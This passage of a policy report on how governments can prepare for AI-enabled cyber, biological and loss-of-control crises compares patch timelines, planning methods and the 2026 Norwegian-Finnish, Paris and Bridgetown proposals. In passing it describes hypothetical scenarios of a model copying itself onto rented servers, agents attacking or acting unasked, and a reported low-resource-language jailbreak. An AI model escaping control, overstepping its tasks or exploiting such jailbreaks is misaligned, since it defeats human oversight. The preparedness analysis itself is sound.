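Adding medians from different samples gives only a rough total. Attackers will have an open-weight equivalent 122 to 213 days after the closed model comes out. If the researcher starts on the day of that release, the hospitals finish about six weeks too late in the worst case and seven weeks early in the best with the slow fix. With the fast fix, they finish in time in both cases.

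Writing the fix is the longest step for a typical flaw. Installing it across a whole country probably takes longer, though, because an attacker may need only one forgotten machine. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a fix for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. If installation takes 180 days, the hospitals finish on day 208 even with the fast fix.

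Many organisations never finish repairing known flaws. The 13,000 organisations in the Verizon data had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures predate the surge in flaws found with AI. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the data and sells tools for this work.

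A government can speed up how quickly software fixes are installed in its own country, even though it can't make a foreign company write them faster. It can keep a list of which hospitals run which software, pay for test machines, and agree in advance when a hospital may take a system offline. Hospitals waiting for a fix can disconnect the affected program from the internet.

Waiting is also riskier than it used to be. The usual 90-day delay before publication works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. An older estimate put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7% a year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. The chance is probably higher now that many people are searching with similar models. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. But Lbath and colleagues see no noticeable change so far in how soon attacks follow disclosure.

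#### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned business leaders that AI was about to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They asked organisations to:

- connect fewer systems to the outside world
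- install fixes faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- tighten control over who can log in
- rehearse their response to a break-in.

The repair times above suggest that "months" was about right, and that many organisations would need most of those months to fix a single flaw. But the statement doesn't specify a model, flaw or date, so a hospital director could use it to argue for a bigger budget but not to decide whether to postpone operations this week. Replacing an old scanner can also take longer than the warning allows.

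The agencies also urged defenders to use AI. Ten days before the statement, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models. The restrictions still applied to the other four countries when the US National Security Agency signed it. A country can still carry out all five listed actions without a frontier model.

### When there is nothing to patch

If a model could guide a novice through making a known virus, a government would have to make an attack harder to carry out and limit its effects, because the human immune system can't be patched like software.

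Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, and governments can track dangerous materials. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. A government can act on those needs without controlling any AI model. To find gaps in the checks, they suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Such gaps matter a great deal because an attacker turned away by nine suppliers can go to a tenth, whereas patching one hospital's software protects that hospital even if others do nothing.

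To limit the effects, Toner suggests disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can quickly produce vaccines or treatments. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but it would still use up most adaptation buffers. Stockpiled masks are ready on the first day and also work against natural outbreaks.

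In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If open-weight models have caught up as quickly in biology as on general tests, that buffer has probably ended. A novice would still need laboratory skill, but a government that hasn't started on screening or stockpiles is late.

Banks can't stop criminals from imitating a customer's voice, but they can delay unusual transfers and call the customer back on a number they already hold. At one bank participating in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A call-back rule would help against the same trick whichever model the attacker used.

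### Three ways to plan

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act". It is reasonable for floods, which have long records. But although a flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Many AI risks are too uncertain for anyone to say whether they fall within those limits.

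An "if-then commitment" ties an action to a threshold instead of a date. A health ministry might decide that if Britain's AI Security Institute reports a model that can take over a well-defended network, every hospital must install urgent fixes within seven days. The ministry can write this rule without knowing when such a model will arrive. But it has to agree on the threshold and trust the report, and somebody has to make the hospitals comply.

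Commitments can also weaken when they become hard to keep. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks have not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve the problem alone.

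The third method, capability-based planning, comes from defence. Planners ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. The "capability" is the government's, not an AI model's, so "response capability" is a clearer term here.

#### Building the list

Mengesha and colleagues begin with four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each, they choose three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations, and look for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. One combination fits criminals using a widely available model, and another fits a single company's agent that attacks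 someone by accident. Planners who work through the questions have to consider more than whatever is in the news. An American planning exercise in the 2000s used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and its list of needs was also weighted toward terrorism.

They then write each response capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "a deployed model". For every scenario, they judge whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

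The table shows how this works with invented scores for three response capabilities. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. A dash means the response isn't relevant.

| Response capability | Criminals attack hospitals | Company's agent attacks by accident | Foreign state attacks the grid | Fake-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in response teams | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
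| Disconnect networks | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | – |
| Shut down rented servers | – | 3, 2 | – | – |

Finally, the government chooses a rule for ranking the responses. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a response scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Response teams pass in all four scenarios, disconnection in two and shutting down servers in one. A government that cares only about decisive actions counts the scenarios in which a response scores 3 for effectiveness and has tolerable side effects. Disconnection then ranks first with two scenarios, and response teams have none.

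The published pilot had a similar result. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, but containing a deployed model ranked first under the rule for decisive actions. If most rules do rank coordination highly, a government can begin with it before its ministers settle how much risk they will accept.

The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. The method also doesn't show how to divide a budget or when to act. To decide when to act, a ministry would still need if-then rules, and forecasts for projects that take years.

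#### Britain as a worked case

Britain already tests its general readiness. In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, led an assessment of 23 national response capabilities, and a red team challenged the findings for the first time. But the national risk register lists AI as a slow, continuing problem instead of a possible emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require.

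The first decision is who leads. The Cabinet Office could be responsible for the list and name one department to lead the response to each kind of crisis. For an attack on hospitals, the health department could lead, with the National Cyber Security Centre advising and the AI Security Institute explaining what the model can do.

The lead department then needs legal powers. Since 2018, regulators have been able to order operators of essential services to correct security failings. In an emergency, ministers can also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make regulations that lapse after 30 days. The government didn't use that power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its lawyers should work out beforehand whether the power would let a minister order a cloud company to shut down a customer's servers.

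The planning itself is cheap. Pairing 65 response capabilities with 28 scenarios gives 1,820 combinations. If three people each spend 15 minutes on every combination, the work takes 1,365 hours, or about eight weeks for five officials. At an assumed £100,000 per official per year, that costs around £75,000. If each judgement took an hour, it would cost about £300,000. A standing team of 20 would cost £2 million a year at the same rate, and replacing old hospital equipment would cost far more than that.

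Officials could rehearse a scenario from the paper in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They would have to say who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and what law would let it act. Halfway through, the organisers might announce that the servers are in another country. A tabletop exercise tests only decisions, though. To test installation, the government could send a harmless software update to 50 hospitals on an ordinary working day and time how long they take to install it.

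Other countries could reuse the scenarios and most of the list, but would have to check their own powers and staff. A country whose hospitals use foreign cloud companies may be unable to shut down the servers, so it would need an agreement with a government that can.

### Plans that other people can see

Even well-made plans can clash. If a hospital group and a power company both plan to call the same security firm after an attack, the firm may not be able to help them both on the same night.

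*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the filings, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the library after drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be shared widely, while access to the filings would be restricted.

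Companies might file empty promises, so Mengesha would give those with good plans advantages such as lighter regulation or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. These incentives matter because a company that prepares pays the whole cost while everyone who depends on it shares the benefit, and because companies like to keep their intentions vague when they negotiate with regulators. A small state could start more simply by asking its ten most important operators whom they would call and checking the answers for duplicates.

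China has a legal framework for some of this work. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the damage and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

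Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mostly with content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt policies that fix thresholds and safeguards in advance. Under their proposals:

- in the first phase, a developer would set its thresholds and open a channel to the authorities
- in the second, it would test its models regularly and watch for suspicious requests
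- in the third, it would restrict a dangerous model and report the emergency
- in the fourth, it would investigate without blaming individuals and rehearse what went wrong.

This gives officials and companies a common sequence to practise before a crisis. But a developer can't restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for China's many open models the third phase has to rely on hospitals, power companies and police. The most important test of such a model therefore comes before the developer publishes the weights.

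### Cost, speed and restraint

Preparing for many scenarios could waste a great deal of money. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the full list would exceed any realistic budget, so they rank it. Less is wasted when one measure serves several scenarios. For example, the team that responds to an AI-enabled attack on a hospital can also handle ordinary ransomware. A £2 million team pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a £200 million outage by one percentage point. Specialised measures for one unlikely scenario are harder to justify, unless the harm would be extreme.

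A more worrying objection is that defence may not keep up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for when safety measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If a hospital can install 40 fixes a month and the number it needs rises from 30 to 65, it falls behind by 25 a month. Researchers also disagree about whether mature software ever runs out of flaws, so finding more of them may not end the problem.

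The buffer can also disappear suddenly. Toner worries that a new technique could turn models people have already downloaded into much better hackers. Booz Allen's tests suggest this concern is realistic, because a cheap harness closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Defences that don't depend on fixing every flaw in time are safer. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed measures and found the most evidence for established secure design practices and the least for measures that relied on AI.

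Confidence in preparation could also weaken the case for holding models back. Kapoor and Narayanan use resilience to argue against strong restrictions on release. They say that such restrictions burden companies instead of attackers, give governments lasting powers over research, and gain a few months at most. They are more favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time. Mengesha, by contrast, holds that preparing for failure does not weaken the case for prevention.

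Delaying a model's release by a few months can help a lot if defenders use the time to prepare. In the hospital example, the slow fix arrives six weeks late in the worst case, so holding back the open-weight model for six weeks would be enough to close the gap. If the hospitals do nothing, the same delay achieves very little. A minister or a company may cite a preparedness plan as a reason to release a model early, which would take away the time the plan needs. Measured results, such as the share of hospitals that have installed a fix, are harder to misuse in this way than a plan alone. Most states can't delay a release anyway, so they don't face a choice between preparing and delaying.

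Preparation is least reassuring if an AI system escapes human control. Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI, because societies have long dealt with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. An escape could happen inside the developer's company before the capability had spread, so outsiders might have no buffer. In the planning pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated response capabilities at once.

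## Proposals for sharing warnings, tests and help between states

Few small states could supply that many responses alone, and most can't test a frontier model themselves. In autumn 2026, governments issued three texts that propose ways to share warnings, tests and help. Norway and Finland published the first on 21 September. France hosted the signing of the second on 9 November, and the third came from a summit that the UN and Barbados held on 23 November.

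### The Norwegian-Finnish call

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has a separate request for each of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
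- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The request to companies is odd because a company can't make its own testing mandatory. It can legally skip a test unless a government has passed a law requiring it.

Shared incident reports would reach other countries only after something had gone wrong. A meeting of states at a capability threshold could happen before anyone was hurt, but the signatories don't propose a threshold or say who would decide that a model had crossed it. The call is stronger on evaluation access, since the signatories ask for trusted evaluation in every region, not only in countries with an AI security institute. It covers little preparation beyond expertise, and no signatory promised to repair its own hospital networks or train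 a response team.

The first to sign were the leaders of the European Commission and 20 states, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. None of the 20 is a low-income country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and there were 32 by 20 November, according to Global Issues. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not among them either. France did, however, host its own meeting seven weeks later.

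### The Paris Call

Companies and governments signed the Paris Call, which covers evaluation, accountability and early warning. The text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. The repository is probably the most useful promise for a state with no developer or institute, because the state could read it without anyone's permission. The format matters a great deal. Astra's ability to write exploits looked tiny or enormous depending on its safeguard settings, so an entry that gave a score without those settings would badly mislead a ministry.

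On accountability, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so they could carry on as they do now. They promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. For open-weight models, they only have to acknowledge the danger of users stripping out safeguards.

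The Paris Call goes further on early warning than the Norwegian-Finnish one. It mentions sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include a dangerous capability that hasn't yet hurt anyone. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If OpenAI, which signed, discovered another model like Astra, the call wouldn't clearly oblige it to warn other governments, such as Kenya's.

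Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers. An employee who thinks a company is hiding a dangerous capability could give officials their first warning of it. For most states, such a channel would work only if it accepted reports from foreigners, since nearly all the employees who know about new models live in other countries.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list, from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports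 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but the United States didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

#### Does it lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems fair, since the text has no deadlines or penalties and no office to check whether anyone has kept their promises. A developer could keep every promise in it and still not tell any foreign government about a dangerous model before releasing it.

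The Paris promises could gain some force in two ways. First, if a large developer copied them into its published safety framework, California could fine it for breaking them. Second, agreeing to the principles could become a condition for access to markets. Macron argued for this at the Bridgetown summit, and if the EU made it law, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign. But the condition would require little of them unless the text first set out far more exact duties.

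Google doesn't refuse all such pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December the company signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed.

### Bridgetown and the proposed UN framework

The organisers of the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, expected about 150 participants and planned no negotiated outcome. The summit issued a call to action for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic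 level of computing power. The Bridgetown proposals are therefore the most concrete of the three on helping poorer states prepare.

At the summit, António Guterres asked UN members to develop a risk management framework within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. Guterres also wants countries to be more open about near misses. At the Security Council the next day, he asked for common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

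Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. That makes it easier for countries to agree on and to ignore. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure agreement on it. An obvious place to negotiate is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* says will take place in New York in May 2027. If open-weight models keep up their recent pace, they will catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks about two or three times before the year is over.

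| | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call and UN proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | 18 leaders of states and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | No negotiated text for states to sign |
| Notable absentees at first | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta | The organisers expected an American diplomat and Chinese experts |
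| Warning | Incident reports; a meeting of states at a threshold | Incident reports, precursor signals and rapid alerts | Incidents and near misses |
| Evaluation access | Enough for evaluators to assess risk; trusted evaluation in every region | Support for evaluators "where appropriate"; a public repository | Common tests and independent evaluation |
| Preparation | Expertise | Links to existing incident response | Investment, pooled computing and national institutions |
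| What binds anyone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, will sign some texts. In February 2026, they were among 86 countries that endorsed a summit declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate. The autumn texts are more specific, and neither country has signed them. Their specificity may be the reason, but with so few texts to compare, the pattern could easily have other causes. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes both countries, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

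### Four ways to organise the help

States without a frontier developer would need someone to test models, send alerts and pay the staff. They could get this help through a network of national institutes, an evaluator shared with their neighbours, a body linked to the UN, or aid. All four options depend to some extent on governments that might refuse to help.

| Design | Who pays | Who supplies models | If Washington refuses | If Beijing refuses |
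|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Each member's government | Developers, through separate agreements | Members lose early access to American models | Members can test Chinese open models only after release |
| Regional evaluator | The states that share it, perhaps with donors | Anyone can download open models; closed ones need an agreement | It tests open models and ordinary public versions | As above |
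| UN-linked body | UN members or voluntary donors | Developers or their governments | It has only public notices to work from, and probably less money | It gets no notice of Chinese releases |
| Global fund and pooled computing | Governments, companies and foundations | Recipients use open or public models | Fewer donors, and possibly no licences for American chips | Fewer donors, or a rival Chinese programme |

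#### A network of national institutes

This design already exists in the network of AI safety institutes that ten members, including Britain, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU, launched in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call names it as a way to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and available to more countries.

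Each government pays for its own institute, so the network is cheap to run. The members have also tested models together, starting with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which they can test without permission. But an unreleased American model is given to one institute under one agreement, and that institute may not be free to share what it finds. In September the US government asked developers to hold new models back from Britain's AISI, which showed that even the best-equipped member could lose access.

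A state without an institute can read what the network's members publish. To get more, it would have to join, which means finding staff who can contribute. Kenya's membership suggests that a country doesn't have to be rich to join. The network could also admit observers who receive alerts but no model access, which would place almost no burden on existing members.

#### A regional evaluator

Several small states could instead fund one institute together. Caribbean states already do this in public health, where a single agency runs a reference laboratory for about two dozen countries and territories. If 15 states shared an AI evaluation institute with 20 staff, at an assumed $100,000 each per year, and spent another $1 million a year on computing and equipment, each state would pay $200,000 a year. A state funding the same institute alone would pay $3 million a year.

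The evaluator could begin with open-weight models, which are cheap to test. It would get each model no earlier than attackers do, but within a week or so of a release it could tell its members whether the new model can do what the closed models did months earlier. A hospital that had postponed its repairs would then know that it could no longer delay them.

The institute could also build a practice network that resembles the region's own power companies and hospitals, which testers in London have little reason to do. This is the harder part of the job because a realistic network takes months to build. The 15 governments would also have to agree on where to put the institute and who sees the results first.

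Regional evaluators would find it harder to get access to unreleased models. A developer might prefer dealing with one secure institute to dealing with 15 separate ministries, but the developer or its government could still refuse. The EU has the strongest version of this design because its AI Office can fine developers that want to sell in its 27 member countries. Few other regions have a market valuable enough to developers to give them similar leverage.

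#### A body that calls states together

The Norwegian-Finnish call proposes that UN members consider an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing frontier models as part of the UN's work.

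Astra shows how a meeting might help. If OpenAI's notice of 7 August had led governments to meet within three days, they would have had 24 days before the public release, and 146 to 236 days before attackers are likely to have an open-weight equivalent. They could have questioned OpenAI together, asked the best-equipped institutes to test the model first, and paired countries that needed help with repairs with those that could offer it.

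This meeting wouldn't have needed American consent, because the notice was public. A body could begin by meeting whenever a developer publishes such a notice, without waiting for anyone to negotiate a reporting duty. But a body that relied on public notices would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported privately to the US government. Developers might also stop publishing notices like the one in August if the resulting meetings became unpleasant for them.

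*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a much stronger body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the institutes' network, promote research and access, set safeguards, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries would have an incentive to take part because only those with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips.

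Chips are an incentive for a country that hopes to train frontier models, but much less of one for a country like Sierra Leone. The scheme also relies on existing American-led export controls, so it can't work if the US government opposes it. Belfield assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power, and accepts that the case for the scheme weakens if better algorithms reduce that need. The institutions might take years or decades to build.

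The United States and China could also use funding to block a body they opposed. Together they are assessed for about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so a body that relied on that budget could lose much of its funding if both objected. Voluntary contributions from the 32 states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call would be safer, and probably enough for a small office that organises meetings and keeps a list of contacts. Inspecting data centres would cost far more and would also need the host country's permission.

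#### A global fund and pooled computing

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, for which he set a $3 billion target earlier in the year. It is the hardest of the four for a superpower to stop, because a fund doesn't need any developer to hand over a model. It could still lose donors, and a GPU pool would probably depend on American chips and export licences.

Pooled computing would help countries adapt models to their own languages and run tests. It gives no warning by itself, and a country that wants to check a few open models can rent the computing it needs. Spending on staff may do more for security. Six low-income countries already have a response team. Assuming a team costs $500,000 a year, giving the other 19 their own would cost $9.5 million a year, about 0.3% of the fund's target. Training the staff would take years, so these teams would help with the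 AI capabilities of 2029 or 2030 but hardly at all with Astra's.

Finlay wants a smaller trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to help poorer governments and researchers attend negotiations. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

### What Indonesia traded

States that need something from a few powerful suppliers have bargained successfully before. In early 2007, Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It was sending virus samples to laboratories in the World Health Organization's influenza network, which passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. Indonesia stopped sharing samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to get in a pandemic.

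The refusal was risky because it left scientists elsewhere with less information about how the virus was changing. If they had missed a dangerous mutation, Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer. But Indonesia had the up-to-date strains that vaccine makers needed.

After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to promptly share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential. In return, vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts to meet at least two commitments from a list. They can, for example, donate about 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, sell another share to the WHO at an affordable price, or license their methods to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the WHO's flu surveillance network also pay half its running costs, a share the framework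 put at $28 million a year.

The framework's contracts bind the companies that sign them, even though the framework isn't a treaty. Contracts like these could give the Paris Call some force without a new treaty. A developer might choose two commitments from a similar list, such as reserving a tenth of its early defensive access for states that have no developer of their own (about 20 organisations in Project Glasswing), or giving the institutes' network a version of each model without safeguards.

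A government with a vaccine factory can override these contracts by banning exports in an emergency, as India largely did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. A contract with an AI developer would have been no better protection against the June cut-off. The flu framework has also never been tested in a flu pandemic, because the last one ended in 2010, before the framework was adopted.

#### What could states offer instead of samples?

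For AI, the closest equivalent of a virus sample is probably evidence from an attack. A developer can see what its users ask a model to do, but not what happens inside a victim's network. With an open-weight model, it can see neither. If criminals use a downloaded model against a power company in Ghana, that company's records may be the first proof that a capability has spread.

Records like these are less scarce than Indonesia's strains were, since many attacks hit rich countries first. Withholding them during an attack could also leave the next victim defenceless. States would do better to agree on terms between attacks. Under those terms, they would send urgent warnings at once, and developers that wanted the full records would promise test results and early notice in return.

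A government could also offer developers knowledge of its country's languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers want to find such gaps, and speakers of the language can find them best. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recommends that countries test models in their own languages to see where they are unsafe. But a developer can hire a few speakers itself, so a government can't expect much in return for this help.

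Access to customers may give countries more leverage if enough of them act together. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and losing its customers would barely affect a developer. The states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call include Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia. If they bought models for their public services only from developers that gave independent evaluators proper access, most companies would take the demand seriously. The states would have to be willing to do without a good model for a while, and the threat wouldn't affect developers that give their weights away.

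### The American objection

According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November, four days before the Bridgetown summit, that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

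Washington has some good reasons for doubt. A large international body would be slow, and most of the countries voting on limits would have no developers of their own to restrain. Secrets leak more easily when more governments know them. China might also sign an agreement and break it, so that only American companies slowed down, and nobody can yet check reliably what a developer does inside its data centres.

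These arguments against binding limits on development are much weaker against an alert list, a common format for test results or money for response teams, none of which requires an American company to delay a model. A state that wants Washington's help might have more success asking for these measures separately, because combining them with calls for an international regulator lets an American official reject everything at once.

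### Do these countries need frontier models at all?

Just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief that partly weakens the case for demanding access. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advises that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones for particular tasks, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve. The panel thinks data is the scarcest investment and the easiest to reuse. A modest language model built from an open one, with rented computing power and good local data, can work well.

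This advice is sensible for a health ministry that wants software to translate patient leaflets, and could save it a lot of money. But it doesn't reduce the danger from other people's models. A hospital that uses only a small local system is just as exposed to an attacker with a frontier model, so its government still needs the warnings and test results. The panel itself wants effective safeguards on frontier models before and during their use.

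The brief does help a small state decide what to ask for. The state can leave competing for frontier access to richer countries and instead ask for advance notice, published tests and help with repairs, which developers and their governments can provide more easily.

### Mottley's switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked at the summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. She also thought a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

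In June, a foreign government showed that it could switch off models that Barbadians might have been using. Mottley wants the buyer to be able to switch them off too. The Paris Call leaves its shutdown mechanisms with the developers, but a purchase contract could let the ministry cancel every account and agent at once, without a notice period or the supplier's agreement. This would be valuable if an agent inside the tax office began doing things that nobody had asked for.

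It would do much less against an outside attack. Someone who uses a model to break into a Barbadian bank is probably in another country, using either an account that Barbados can't close or a model running on their own machines. Mottley's demand for payment is more relevant to such attacks, but enforcing it would require a court with power over the developer and proof of which model the attacker used.

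A country also has to be able to manage without the model after switching it off. If the same model answers emergency calls and schedules operations, turning it off may do more harm in the first hours than leaving it on. Barbados would need a second supplier or a manual procedure, and its staff would have to practise working without the model before an emergency.
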